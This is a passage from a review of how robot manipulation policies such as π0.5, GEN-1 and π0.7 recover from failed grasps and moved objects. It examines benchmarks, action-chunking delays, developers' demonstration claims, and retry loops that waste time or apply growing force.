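On 40 familiar tasks, π0.5 failed in 139 of 2,000 simulated runs, and reruns with the bias succeeded in 65 of them (47%, 95% interval 39–55%). On tasks outside its training set, they succeeded in 33 of 328 (10%, interval 7–14%). Kwon and colleagues wrote corrections only where the robot had reached for the right object but moved too far, not far enough or with the wrong force. Such errors accounted for 22% of the unfamiliar instructions on which π0.5 failed. In at least half of the others, it had misunderstood the instruction, so grasping lower wouldn't have helped.

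The figure of 65 in 139 is much higher than Park and colleagues' 20.9%, but the policies and tasks differ. Kwon and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no plain-retry baseline. In one check, they replayed a correction on all 50 runs of a task in which the robot puts a mug in a microwave. The correction fixed 5 of 9 failures but broke 8 of 41 successes. If each run independently had an 82% chance of success, plain reruns would on average fix about 7 of the failures and break about 7 of the successes. The five recoveries on this task are therefore no evidence that the correction helped.

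Luck is a less convincing explanation for the other results. When a language model wrote the same kind of correction from the same videos, none of the failed runs were rescued in up to ten tries. If new noise often rescued these runs, some of those tries should have succeeded, unless the model's corrections made success less likely.

The results are even stronger on a real robot. After Kwon and colleagues moved the robot's base, π0.5 succeeded in 10 of 30 pick-and-place trials in each of two conditions with a familiar object. With human corrections, it succeeded in all 30 trials of each. With a new object, corrections raised its successes from 2 to 24 out of 30. In the runs that needed corrections, they applied them in every trial, so the score would have dropped if a correction had spoiled a trial that would otherwise have succeeded. On two longer tasks, folding a shirt and stacking boxes,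 the robot failed all 30 trials with and without corrections.

These trials show that a small change can fix an error that recurs in every run. But the robot applied the change in a new episode, so the change improved a first attempt, not a retry after a miss. A person also had to work out what had gone wrong, which the policy must do itself in an adapted retry.

### Missing counts for VLA policies

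None of these tests of VLA policies reports success separately for the first, second and third attempts, or counts how often a retry changes strategy. The SO-101 benchmark reports recoveries but not attempts or time per success. Park and colleagues, like Kwon and colleagues, mainly rerun whole episodes. The agent benchmarks have more detailed counts, but no plain-rerun baseline to show how many successes on later attempts were luck. Dr. Grasp-RL comes closest to the missing per-attempt results by counting successes on later attempts, but it isn't a VLA policy.

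Small samples are another obstacle. A benchmark would need about 280 recovery opportunities per policy to distinguish recovery rates of 31% and 21% with 80% power at the 5% significance level. The SO-101 policies had between 26 and 39 each, so a real-robot test would need roughly seven to eleven times as many trials. Simulation makes that many trials practical, but it may leave out the loose joints and delays that cause many failures on a cheap arm. A benchmark also needs to record damage separately, because otherwise a robot that crushes a box before grasping it gets full credit for recovering.

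## Tests in which an object is moved mid-task

Experimenters can study recovery by moving an object while the robot is working, rather than waiting for the robot to make a mistake. This lets them choose when the disturbance happens and repeat it for every policy. A person usually moves the object by hand in tests on a real robot, while the software changes its position in simulation. Papers often present the results as evidence of recovery, although a policy can pass most of these tests without an adapted retry.

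### What each disturbance tests

In the cup task, someone could slide the cup sideways while the arm is reaching for it. *RobotAgentBench* (2026) includes a similar test, in which a visible human hand moves a product along a shelf as the robot approaches. To pass, a policy has to respond to new images in time, but its grasp at the new position is still a first attempt rather than a retry. Moving the destination after the robot has picked up the object tests the same ability later in the task.

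Someone could instead take the cup out of the gripper, which tests whether the policy detects that its grip is empty. A policy that tracks progress by the arm's posture will probably continue to the shelf without the cup. Simulations can create a similar situation by interfering with the gripper, as the test in *RePO-VLA* does. *HELM* (2026) sometimes switches the gripper between open and closed. The original grasp was sound, so repeating it may be enough to pass.

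A person could also undo a finished step, for example by taking the cup back off the shelf. The policy then has to infer its progress from the current scene. A memoryless policy may have an advantage because it has no outdated record that the step is complete.

In all these cases, an outside disturbance causes the problem, and the robot's usual strategy still works once it is directed at the object's new position. The policy never has to detect that its own strategy failed. Even the policy in Liu and colleagues' proof, which has no record of failures, could pass, because the disturbance changes the image it receives. Passing therefore doesn't show that a policy makes adapted retries.

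In *Diffusion Policy*, Chi, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a robot to push a T-shaped block onto a target and then move its hand to an end zone. When someone shifted the block during the final adjustments, the robot pushed it back from the opposite side. When someone moved the block after the robot had finished pushing, the robot turned back from the end zone and corrected it. No demonstration contained this behaviour. Chi and colleagues measured a 95% success rate over 20 trials, but they tried these disturbances in a separate episode, so they give no success rate for recovering from them.

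The same method, which responded well to a moved block, did much worse after the robot's own mistakes in another task. A two-armed robot unrolled a mat in 15 of 20 trials. Its main failures began with a missed grasp, after which it got stuck repeating the same behaviour. The two tasks used separately trained networks, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

*DA-GRD* (2026) describes a test that comes closer to requiring adaptation, although its system isn't a VLA policy. After the robot has planned a grasp, the simulator shifts the object by up to 5 cm along each horizontal axis, may also rotate it, and switches off the cameras. The robot then has to find the object and choose a new grasp using only touch.

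### Why a policy can respond too late

A policy may fail a test with a moved object simply because it is still carrying out an action chunk it predicted before the object moved. If the robot carries out a one-second chunk without a new image, a cup sliding at 10 cm/s moves 10 cm before the chunk ends.

Computing the chunk adds to the delay. Let T be the time the robot spends carrying out a chunk, d the time needed to compute it, and s the object's speed. By the last movement of the chunk, the object has moved

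s × (T + d)

since the camera took the image on which the chunk is based. Pan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Corrector*, measured about 0.23 seconds for one prediction by π0.5 on a data-centre graphics processor. With T = 1 second and s = 10 cm/s, the distance is 12.3 cm.

After a single sudden shift, two trials with the same policy and the same shift can end differently, because the outcome depends on when the shift happens to fall within a chunk. If someone moves the cup when the hand is 10 cm away and approaching at 20 cm/s, the hand will reach the old position in half a second. If the shift comes at a random point in a one-second chunk, the chunk will end before the hand arrives in only half the trials, even ignoring computing time.

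### Shorter execution and real-time chunking

The simplest remedy is to carry out fewer movements before the next prediction. *Closed-Loop Action Chunks with Dynamic Corrections for Training-Free Diffusion Policy* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated version of the block-pushing task with 50 starting positions. In the disturbed runs, the simulator moved the block slightly at every step, in a direction that either stayed constant or changed every 50 steps.

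| Movements per prediction | No disturbance | Constant direction | Changing direction | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 88.4% | 58.2% | 52.8% | 7.1 ms |
| 1 | 84.6% | 76.1% | 61.6% | 53.6 ms |
| 8, with a small correction at every step | 92.5% | 77.6% | 71.9% | 7.4 ms |

Making a new prediction at every step helped greatly when the block was moving, but it slightly reduced success when the block was still and took almost eight times as much computing. Wu and colleagues suspect that successive predictions don't join up well, which makes the motion less coordinated. Large VLA policies are also limited by speed. At 50 movements a second, predicting each movement separately would leave at most 0.02 seconds per prediction, less than a tenth of the time that Pan and colleagues measured.

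In the compromise shown in the last row, a small network uses recent images to adjust each movement in an existing chunk. *Leave No Observation Behind* (Sendai, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar correction for VLA policies. This correction leaves the large network unchanged, but developers have to train the small one.

Real-time chunking instead computes the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) measures the computing delay in control steps. If the delay is d steps and the robot switches chunks at step j, computation has to start by step j − d. This removes the pause between chunks, but the new chunk is still based on an image from d steps before the switch.

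A robot that moves without pausing can still react slowly. *FASTER* (2026) criticises existing real-time methods for concentrating on smooth transitions and often overlooking reaction time. Pan and colleagues estimate that an arm making ten movements a second starts to respond 0.3 to 0.6 seconds after a change if its policy makes a new prediction every three movements. With a prediction about every 26 movements, they estimate that the arm can take up to 2.9 seconds to start responding, but the policy makes roughly a ninth as many predictions.

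### Cutting a chunk short

VLA-Corrector tries to avoid frequent predictions by interrupting a chunk only when something unexpected happens:

1. Before deployment, a small network learns from demonstrations how a movement should change the features that the policy extracts from camera images.
2. While the robot works, the system compares the predicted change p with the observed change q. The mismatch is E = 1 − cos(p, q), which is 0 when the two point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.
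3. An interruption requires unusually high mismatch over five steps. The threshold is the median of the last 15 scores plus three times their typical deviation from it.
4. The system discards the rest of the chunk, and the policy generates a new one from the current image. For this one prediction, the system also steers the movement in a direction meant to compensate for the drift.

Pan and colleagues estimate that the robot stops its old movements about 0.4 seconds after a change. Predicting new ones takes another 0.24 seconds, so an object moving at 10 cm/s would travel about 6 cm before the robot started them. By comparison, a full chunk of 50 movements on this arm would last five seconds.

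They tested the method on a real arm with π0.5. In each disturbed trial, a person moved either the object just before the grasp or its destination just before placement or insertion. The success rates over 20 trials per task were:

| Task | π0.5 | With VLA-Corrector |
|---|---|---|
| Put a cube in a bowl, undisturbed | 65% | 70% |
| Object moved before the grasp | 45% | 75% |
| Destination moved before placement | 40% | 70% |
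| Target moved before insertion or alignment | 35% | 60% |

Across the three tasks in which the object was moved, VLA-Corrector raised the number of successes from 24 to 41 out of 60, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The tests with and without VLA-Corrector used the same policy weights and the same rule for when to move the object. Pan and colleagues describe the distance the object was moved only as physically recoverable, so another laboratory couldn't reproduce the difficulty exactly.

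The contribution of the interruption itself is less certain. On MetaWorld, a set of simulated tasks without added disturbances, cutting chunks short raised π0.5's success rate from 48.7% to 60.4%, and steering raised it to 64.4%. But when Pan and colleagues compared the method with real-time chunking at a similar number of predictions, interruptions reached 62.4% without steering and 67.1% with it, while regular predictions reached 61.3%. Each method had 2,500 runs. On these undisturbed tasks, interrupting at the right moment added little to regular replanning, and most of the advantage came from steering. Timing could matter more when an object moves suddenly, but this experiment didn't test that.

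The gain also varies between Pan and colleagues' own experiments. They report averages from 54.3% to 64.4% for the full method, against the same baseline of 48.7%. Differences in the small network's training data may explain part of this spread.

The method adds little computing time. The monitor takes 27 milliseconds per check but runs while the robot moves, and steering adds 11 milliseconds to the prediction after an interruption. The need for training data from the right setting is a larger drawback. A monitor trained on LIBERO raised success on MetaWorld by only 3.1 points, compared with 10.0 for one trained on MetaWorld. The method is also limited to recoveries that the original policy can generate.

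### Success rates with and without a disturbance

A larger simulated test shows that policies respond very differently to different disturbances. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining Recovery*, disturbed the long tasks in LIBERO once per episode, at an early, middle or late point. Each percentage below averages 600 episodes, 200 for each of the three moments:

| Policy | Object displaced | Object tipped over | Failed grasp | Arm knocked off course |
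|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 43.8% | 28.0% | 65.0% | 37.0% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 16.3% | 15.5% | 46.0% | 15.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13.5% | 10.3% | 65.0% | 18.7% |
| VLA-Adapter | 10.8% | 10.5% | 65.0% | 21.3% |
| X-VLA | 6.2% | 9.7% | 51.2% | 60.5% |

Pan and colleagues report 92.4% for a version of π0.5 on the same tasks without disturbances. The two teams may have used different weights, but the gap is probably too large for that to explain it. X-VLA performed best when something knocked the arm off course and worst when an object moved, so results for one kind of disturbance can't stand in for results for another.

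Zhang and colleagues' own method, CoRe, raised π0.5's average over the four disturbances from 43.5% to 88.2%. But CoRe resets the scene by moving relevant objects back to where they were before it returns control to the policy, so the gain doesn't show that the policy learned to deal with the new arrangement. The 88.2% also includes resets that the arm might not manage by itself. Allowing for this, the estimate is 81.9%.

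*Tripwire* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) presents RoboHD, a benchmark that puts a simulated person in the kitchen with the robot. It has 42 scenes for each of four kinds of disturbance. The person may move an object, change a fixture (for example by closing the fridge), block the robot's path, or do unrelated work nearby. The person acts when the robot reaches a certain state, such as approaching an object, so a faster robot doesn't avoid the disturbance.

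The best policy succeeded in 61.9% of scenes without a person and 20.8% with one. Any contact with the person counts as a failure, and this policy touched the person in about half of its episodes, so the drop partly measures safety around people rather than recovery.

In the scenes with unrelated work, the person is present but leaves the task's objects alone. Across the four policies, 30 of these 168 runs succeeded, compared with 14 of 168 when the person moved an object and 23 of 168 when the person changed a fixture. Moving an object made the task harder, but much of the difficulty came from the person's presence alone.

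Chen and colleagues also let a language model supervise the policy and write small programs that interrupt it when something changes. On a real robot, this system hung up a mug or a towel in 25 of 40 trials in which a person blocked the arm or moved the target object. The policy alone succeeded in 1 of 40 trials, and a supervisor that regained control only after each call to the policy ended succeeded in 5, so timely interruptions were important. A check took 0.24 seconds on average, and a decision by the language model took 4.3 seconds. The simulated tests paused the physics during both, so their results leave out a delay that a real robot can't avoid.

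### Suites with moving objects and suites with new layouts

Some simulated suites keep objects moving during the episode instead of shifting them once. *DynamicVLA* (Xie, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces one with 2,800 scenes and 206 objects. DOMINO, from *Towards Generalizable Robotic Manipulation in Dynamic Environments* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), has 35 tasks and more than 110,000 demonstrations. *DynaWM* (Chang and Deng, 2026) varies the speed and path of objects across 32 scenarios.

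These suites mainly test whether a policy can intercept an object. Fang and colleagues attribute poor results partly to policies that use a single image, which shows where an object is but not how fast it is moving. If a prediction takes 0.23 seconds and the policy aims at the position in its latest image, its aim will be 2.3 cm behind an object moving at 10 cm/s. Knowing the object's speed solves this problem, but to adapt a retry, the policy must know what failed.

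*RoboCerebra* (2025) is closer to the tests with hand-moved objects, because one of its six task types introduces unexpected changes during a long task. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tests policies under conditions such as new camera positions, lighting and scene layouts. Its layout tests change where objects start or add distracting objects, according to *OFlow* (2026). The objects then stay put unless the robot moves them, so a policy could in principle pass using only its first image. Good results on LIBERO-Plus are evidence that a policy can handle unfamiliar scenes, but not that it reacts to changes during a task.

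### When, how far and by whom

When the object is moved can affect the result considerably. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, π0.5's success rates at the three moments had a standard deviation of 7.0 points, which means the best and worst differed by 12 to 14 points. Some of that difference may be chance, but testing at only one moment could have made the policy look noticeably better or worse.

If an object moves only a short distance, the policy may not need to react. A gripper that opens to 8 cm can still close around a 4 cm cup after the cup has moved 2 cm. *HELM* samples each displacement uniformly from −5 to 5 cm along each axis, so about one horizontal shift in eight is smaller than 2 cm. It also disturbs the scene between steps, when the policy may have more time to respond than during a reach. A large shift may put the object out of reach. *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026) excludes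 trials in which the object leaves the workspace or can no longer be recovered. This is reasonable if the disturbance caused the problem, but it would inflate the score of a policy that knocked the object away itself.

When a person moves the object, their hand can hide it from the cameras, and the demonstrations may never have included a hand. The person may also move the object more gently for a policy they favour, even unintentionally. *Spatial Attention* (2026) avoids some of these problems by moving a cube with a motorised camera slider, which it places in five orientations. A simulator can repeat a shift exactly, but if the object jumps instantly, the policy has no motion to observe.

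*ARSTAG* (2026) shows robots recovering after an operator moves the target, and it describes these as selected examples, separate from its 40 measured trials. *RoboBrain 2.5* (2026) shows a run in which a hand shifts a board and the robot misses the new position, then realigns and completes the insertion. Because the robot misses and tries again, this is closer to a retry than most such tests, but one run can't establish a recovery rate.

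To make such a test interpretable, a report should give:

- the moment of the disturbance, including the hand's distance from the object and how much of the current chunk remained
- the distance, direction and speed of the movement, and whether the old grasp would still have worked
- who or what moved the object, whether the cameras could see it happen, and whether the person knew which policy was running
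- the length of a chunk, the computing time, and whether a simulation paused during computation
- the number of trials and the success rate with and without the disturbance, from the same starting scenes
- any excluded trials and the reason for excluding them
- whether the robot first missed at the old position, and what it changed on each later attempt

A useful control would be a sham disturbance, in which a person reaches into the scene and touches the object without moving it. This would separate the effect of the hand's presence from the effect of moving the object. To test for adapted retries, experimenters would also need to make the robot's usual strategy fail for a reason the cameras can't show, as Torne and colleagues did with the fridge door.

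## Developers' demonstrations and their claims

Companies that develop robot models make stronger claims about retrying than most researchers do. Their robots often pack or fold things for hours, and their videos include some impressive recoveries. But the companies seldom publish how often a robot failed, how many attempts it made, or what its training recordings contained.

### GEN-1 and its 99%

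In April 2026, the robotics company Generalist announced GEN-1, a large model that controls robot arms in real time. Generalist trained it from scratch on recordings of physical work and presents it as a step beyond VLA policies, but the robot still has to do something after a missed grasp. The company reports an average success rate of 99%, compared with 64% for its previous model, GEN-0, and 19% for a version without pre-training. It gives separate rates for three tasks:

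| Task | No pre-training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The averages of these columns match the published averages, so the 99% figure probably covers only these tasks. Generalist acknowledges lower rates on some other tasks it has tried.

The announcement doesn't give the number of runs, so the precision of the 99% is unknown. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* calculates that a 90% success rate over 70 runs has a 95% confidence interval of 80.5% to 95.9%. If GEN-1 succeeded in 99 of 100 runs, the interval would be about 95% to nearly 100%. Even the lower end is well above GEN-0's rates, so the improvement is probably real if the company counted every run. But a success rate doesn't show how often the robot retried.

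Generalist makes a separate claim about recovery, which it calls "improvisation". It says its robot finds ways to recover when large, soft objects end up in unexpected shapes. In another example, the robot sorts car parts into a kit, and a bump can leave a washer badly placed in its gripper. The robot may then put the washer down and grasp it again, push it partway into a slit to get a better grip, or use its other hand. If the robot chooses between these manoeuvres according to how the washer has slipped, this is close to an adapted retry. But the company doesn't report how many washers slipped or how often each manoeuvre worked.

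Digitec, a Swiss online retailer with a news section, quotes Generalist researcher Felix Yanwei Wang from a company video: "Nobody has programmed the robot to learn from mistakes - and yet it does". The first half is probably true, but it would be true of almost any policy that learns its movements from data. It rules out a hand-written rule like the one Larchenko and colleagues added to reopen the gripper after a miss, but the training data could still include recordings in which people make mistakes and correct them. "Learn" is also too strong for the washer example, since a robot can regrasp a slipped part without doing better the next time.

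### What the human recordings contain

GEN-1 is pre-trained on more than half a million hours of data from people doing manual work, with no robot data. The people use light, hand-held grippers that record their movements and video. About one hour of robot data then adapts the model to each task and to the robot.

In an earlier post about what it calls physical commonsense, Generalist says these devices let people react naturally, so its recordings capture "reflexes, micro-corrections, and real-time recovery". The company contrasts them with recordings of remotely controlled robots, where delays and a poor sense of touch make operators slow and deliberate. The post dates from the time of GEN-0, but GEN-1 learned from a larger collection made with the same kind of device. The best explanation for GEN-1's recoveries is that it learned them at least partly from people recovering. Its training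 data included failures, so it isn't an example of retrying that appears without them.

As an everyday example of physical commonsense, the same post describes how a person may briefly set down a heavy object that starts to slip, to get a better grip. One of GEN-1's recoveries with a washer is almost the same. Generalist describes the washer manoeuvres as "well outside the training distribution", which may be right for that part and that slit. But putting an object down and gripping it again is probably common in manual work. If people fumbled an object once every ten minutes, half a million hours of manual work would contain three million fumbles.

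That would still be a considerable achievement, because the model has to transfer a behavior from human hands to a robot arm with very little robot data. It would also fit *EgoRecovery*'s finding that human recordings of recoveries can partly replace robot ones.

Reinforcement learning may have contributed too. Generalist says GEN-1's training included learning from experience and human guidance, and that experience helped the robot work faster than the demonstrations. The company hasn't published a comparison that removes one of these factors and counts recoveries, so we don't know how much each contributed.

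Generalist attributes improvisation to large-scale pre-training. Its best evidence about scale comes from *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, which describes a collection of 270,000 hours of recordings. The company pre-trained models on different amounts of this data, then trained each on the same 5.6 hours of task recordings. In blind comparisons on real robots, models pre-trained on more data succeeded more often. But larger collections also contain more slips and corrections, so this experiment can't separate the effect of scale from the effect of recorded recoveries. A fairer test would compare two collections of equal size, one with the slips and corrections removed.

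### GEN-1.5 and its 30 seconds of memory

Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, describes a model with a 30-second memory. To teach it a new task, a person places one 3- to 12-second recording in this memory, and the robot tries the task without further training. Across ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, it succeeded 59% of the time on average. Ten small training updates on five minutes of recordings per task raised the average to 83%. The company doesn't give the number of trials.

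In principle, the memory could also help the model avoid repeating a grasp that has just failed, as the MEM policy did with chopsticks. The example recording leaves 18 to 27 seconds of memory for the robot's own recent observations, enough for several quick grasps. But Generalist reports no test with the failed attempt removed from memory, and a failure from half a minute ago is no longer in memory.

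Generalist says that GEN-1.5 can recover from mistakes even on tasks it has learned from a single example. When the company put recordings of two different tasks in the model's memory, the robot joined the tasks with regrasps and recoveries that neither recording contained. These recoveries can't be copies of the examples, but they may come from pre-training. In another clip, the robot uses its free hand to remove a toy brick stuck to its fingertips. In the best-known example, the robot lifts a sheet of paper off a bowl before putting a block inside, which is a sensible response to an obstacle but not a retry, because nothing has failed yet.

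To support its claim that some behaviours are new, Generalist searched the descriptions of about 1.9 million scenes in its pre-training data. To its knowledge, none shows someone using a dustpan to lift a block and tip it into a bowl, as its robot did. This kind of search works fairly well for an unusual tool but would work less well for retries, because a description of someone packing a box is unlikely to mention that they dropped it once.

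The company also reports that improvisation is more frequent than in GEN-1, and stronger when the model has had fewer training updates on a task. It suggests that a lightly adapted model keeps more of the varied behaviour it learned in pre-training. This is plausible and resembles Black and colleagues' idea that varied recordings teach recovery while polished ones teach skill. But the ten updates that should weaken improvisation also raised average success by 24 percentage points. The adapted robot may have needed fewer recoveries, or it may have become worse at recovering while its first attempts improved enough to outweigh the loss. Counts of misses and recoveries before and after the updates would distinguish the two.

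### π0.7 and its labelled failures

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) uses "emergent" mainly for combining familiar skills in new tasks, not for retrying. It comes closest to a claim about retrying when it describes a robot asked to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. The robot did part of the task after "a few false starts" but didn't finish it.

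π0.7 did much better when a person gave it step-by-step instructions for the task, so the improvement came from the person's better plan. Its developer then used these coaching sessions to train a high-level policy that produces the instructions itself. Park and colleagues found that written corrections rarely helped VLA policies, but their corrections described how to move the gripper. An instruction that names the next step is closer to what π0.7 received in training.

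Physical Intelligence says that π0.7's training data includes poor runs. The data includes runs by earlier policies, labeled for quality and speed so that π0.7 doesn't learn to imitate the bad ones indiscriminately. It also includes experience collected while training π∗0.6 with reinforcement learning. If π0.7 goes back for a dropped object, it may therefore have learned this from other robots' recoveries, including some that reinforcement learning had already strengthened.

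The company's charts show π0.7 matching the success rates of the specialised π∗0.6 policies at laundry, espresso and box building, sometimes with higher throughput. This is good evidence that one general policy can acquire the skills of several specialised ones. As with π∗0.6, the charts don't show how much of the performance comes from better first attempts and how much from better recoveries.

The air fryer example also shows that a behaviour can be hard to trace to its source, even with full access to the data. After a lot of searching, Physical Intelligence found two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer, along with related recordings in a public dataset. A second grasp after a miss would be harder to find, because it usually has no name to search for.

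Other developers' claims can concern different abilities. For example, Digitec credits Google's Gemini Robotics models with understanding and carrying out general instructions, which a robot can do without being able to recover from a failed attempt.

### GPT-6 Astra: a longer memory and slower hands

The newsletter Understanding Robots describes how OpenAI employee Thijs Simonian connected the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm, gave it paintbrushes and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. The result was very good after five iterations. *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, adds that the arm cost about $150 and that Astra checked camera images as it painted.

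Astra can compare an earlier result with the picture and reason about what to change, which a memoryless policy can't do. But if each iteration began on a fresh sheet, Astra improved between episodes, which isn't evidence that it retries within one. Correcting a bad brushstroke in the same painting would be closer to a retry.

Painting also suits a slow robot because the paper doesn't move. Astra pauses for seconds between movements, which is too slow to reach for falling objects as GEN-1 reportedly does. A cup that slips off a 75 cm table hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds. When someone had Astra directly control a walking four-legged robot at 50 commands a second, it kept going for only five seconds. Claude Opus 5, another general model, took seven minutes to put a block in a paper-covered bowl, compared with seven seconds for a specialised model.

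In outside tests, Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials but fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess in only 2 of 20. The 95% confidence intervals are about 75% to 100% and 1% to 32%, so the difference is clear even with so few trials. Understanding Robots attributes the block result to Robocurve, an independent evaluator, which measured a 5% success rate for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the same task.

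These counts don't include the number of attempts within each trial. The puzzle result suggests why a memory of earlier attempts may not be enough. If each attempt to fit the piece had a 1% chance of success, a robot that made ten attempts would succeed only about 10% of the time, even if the model correctly identified what had gone wrong.

*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports a test by Toloka, a company that sells training data. Astra controlled a two-armed robot and succeeded in 90% of runs on the harder of two object-selection tests, compared with 30% for conventional control software. The testers had to adjust the set-up for Astra's delays. Each episode cost about $5, so a robot that needs many slow retries would be expensive to use for simple tasks such as moving a block.

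### What counts, long runs and clips can show

The developers' claims rest on very different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence offered | Missing for a judgement about retrying |
|---|---|---|
| Astra puts a block in a bowl | 19 successes in 20 trials | Attempts per trial |
| GEN-1 succeeds at three tasks | Percentages without the number of runs | Runs, misses and recoveries |
| GEN-1.5 does ten tasks after one example | An average without the number of runs | Runs, misses and recoveries |
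| π0.7 matches specialised policies | Charts of success and throughput | Misses and recoveries |
| GEN-1 works for long periods without help | Videos of long runs | Misses, and the rule for ending a run |
| GEN-1 saves a slipping washer | Selected examples | How often it tries and fails |
| GEN-1.5 corrects its own mistakes | Selected examples | How often it tries and fails |
| π0.7 makes several starts at the air fryer | One video of an unfinished task | Whether later starts differ from earlier ones |
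| Astra improves a painting | One widely shared example | Other paintings, and what changed each time |

A robot's success rate shows how reliable it is under the test conditions. Measuring how it retries also requires counting the failed attempts within each trial.

A viewer can count every attempt in an uncut video, such as the *RaC* recording of shirt hanging. Generalist's long runs are more impressive but harder to use for such a count. In separate runs without intervention, GEN-1 sorted car parts for more than an hour, folded 86 T-shirts, packed more than 100 phones, serviced more than 200 vacuum cleaners, folded more than 200 boxes and packed more than 1,800 blocks.

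"Without intervention" means that nobody helped the robot, but it may still have missed. Generalist also shows several of these long runs at 50 times normal speed, so a two-second regrasp lasts 0.04 seconds, or about one frame of video. Viewers can see that the work continued, but they can hardly count the retries.

The length of a streak also depends on when the company starts and stops counting. A robot that folds 99% of boxes correctly has only a 13% chance of folding 200 in a row correctly (0.99²⁰⁰). GEN-1's true rate may be higher than 99%, the company may have chosen its best run, or the streak may include errors that the robot handled by itself. The last possibility would be the most relevant to retrying, but Generalist doesn't define what would have ended a streak.

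A selected clip can show only that a recovery happened at least once. If a robot missed 500 times during months of development and recovered from 2% of those misses, the company would have ten good clips. Clips can still show researchers a strategy that nobody expected, such as using a slit to turn a washer, which they can then test.

Some demonstrations give developers less control over what the audience sees. Generalist ran a live demonstration at GTC, NVIDIA's technology conference, where nobody could edit out a failure. Physical Intelligence attempted household challenges proposed by Benjie Holson, including spreading peanut butter and putting a key in a lock. The company couldn't pick tasks that suited its model, but it could still choose which runs to show.

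Nobody can calculate a recovery rate without the number of failures, or tell an identical retry from an adapted one without a record of each attempt. Outsiders would need access to the training data, or at least an experiment that removes the recorded recoveries from that data, to establish where the retry behaviour came from.

### Why long runs and customers still matter

Developers have a good argument for testing robots over long periods. If a failure happens once in every 200 boxes, a laboratory test of 20 boxes has about a 90% chance of missing it, while a run of 1,800 would include about nine cases. In a long run, the robot may also have to deal with the consequences of earlier mistakes, such as a misplaced part, which a tester would normally clear away before the next trial.

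Customers expose robots to conditions that developers wouldn't think to test. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a Fauna Robotics robot that could walk on almost every floor until it reached an unusually rough carpet. Some of Agility Robotics' older robots occasionally shut down while crouching because a chip had gradually bent out of position. Both examples show how much a short test on a new robot in a familiar room can leave out, although neither involves a failed grasp.

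Generalist has given GEN-1 to early customers, and Physical Intelligence points to partners who use its models. Months of such use could provide better evidence about retrying than any laboratory test. For others to learn from it, the companies would have to publish how often people stepped in, how often the robot failed without anyone stepping in, and what the robot did after those failures. A customer's decision to keep using a robot is some evidence that it works well enough, but an employee may be putting dropped parts back for it.

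Independent trials of these companies' newest models are hard to find. *Robocurve*, Y Combinator's profile of an evaluator it invests in, argues that laboratories test their own models and that nobody really knows how good anyone else's are. Robocurve has a commercial interest in saying so, but the criticism applies to the claims about GEN-1, GEN-1.5 and π0.7. Outsiders have tested the older π0.5 much more thoroughly, and Yu and Qiu counted its recoveries on their cheap arm.

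Independent rankings also require careful interpretation. Astra briefly ranked first, ahead of π0.5, on RoboDojo, an academic benchmark with 42 simulated tasks. It did very well on tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number, but struggled with precise movements, so a few more precision tasks could have put another model first.

In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside users through a trial service. Users can train the models on their own recordings and run them on their own robots, so laboratories could test for themselves how the models respond to deliberately caused misses, even if the company's training data stays private.

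## Retries that never end, grow more forceful or cause damage

Retrying can do harm in several ways. A robot stuck in a repetition loop wastes time but may leave the scene unchanged. In other cases, the robot presses harder or pushes the objects further out of place with each attempt. A single retry can also crush a cup or knock it off the table. These hazards need different safeguards. For example, a limit of five attempts ends a loop but doesn't prevent the robot from breaking a cup on the second grasp.

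### Loops that waste time

*Practice Is Not Free* documents a loop in its first unattended session, in which a cheap arm moved a cube back and forth between a table and a tray. Each direction had its own small policy, and neither was a VLA policy. Late in the session, the policy for fetching the cube from the tray failed twice in a row, each time hovering 1 to 2 cm above the cube, too high to grasp it. A simple program chose the next task from the cube's location, so it would have kept choosing the same policy, and each attempt took 48 seconds. Failed attempts took up 242 of the session's 434 seconds of policy execution (56%).

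Each attempt had a time limit, but this couldn't end the loop because the program then started another attempt. To stop a loop, a limit has to cover the whole series of attempts.

*CoachSI* (2026) tested a VLA policy and a policy of another type on long household tasks and found that they rarely got out of a stall by carrying on. In 97% of continuations from a stalled state, the robot made no further progress within 320 steps, although the VLA policy succeeded in 86.2% of episodes when the task was a single step. Giving the policies the correct next step as their instruction increased subgoal completion by a factor of 4.6, or 10.5 percentage points. This implies a rise from about 3% to about 13%, so most stalls remained unresolved even with the correct instruction.

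Nearly all the failed trials on the SO-101 arm contained a repetition loop, and the MEM policy sometimes wiped a surface indefinitely when it had no visual record.

Hand-written retries can loop too. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), a language model repeatedly revises a robot's control program. One version retried missed grasps in about 20% of episodes but used the same 1.5 cm position offset each time, so a miss caused by the geometry of the scene would recur. Peng and colleagues' force-based switching rule has no limit on attempts either, so if the cup has rolled out of reach, the search continues until the episode ends.

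### How force grows without any intent

Many robot arms behave somewhat like a spring when something blocks them. Such a compliant arm pushes in proportion to the gap between the position the controller commands, x_c, and the position the arm has reached, x:

F = k · (x_c − x)

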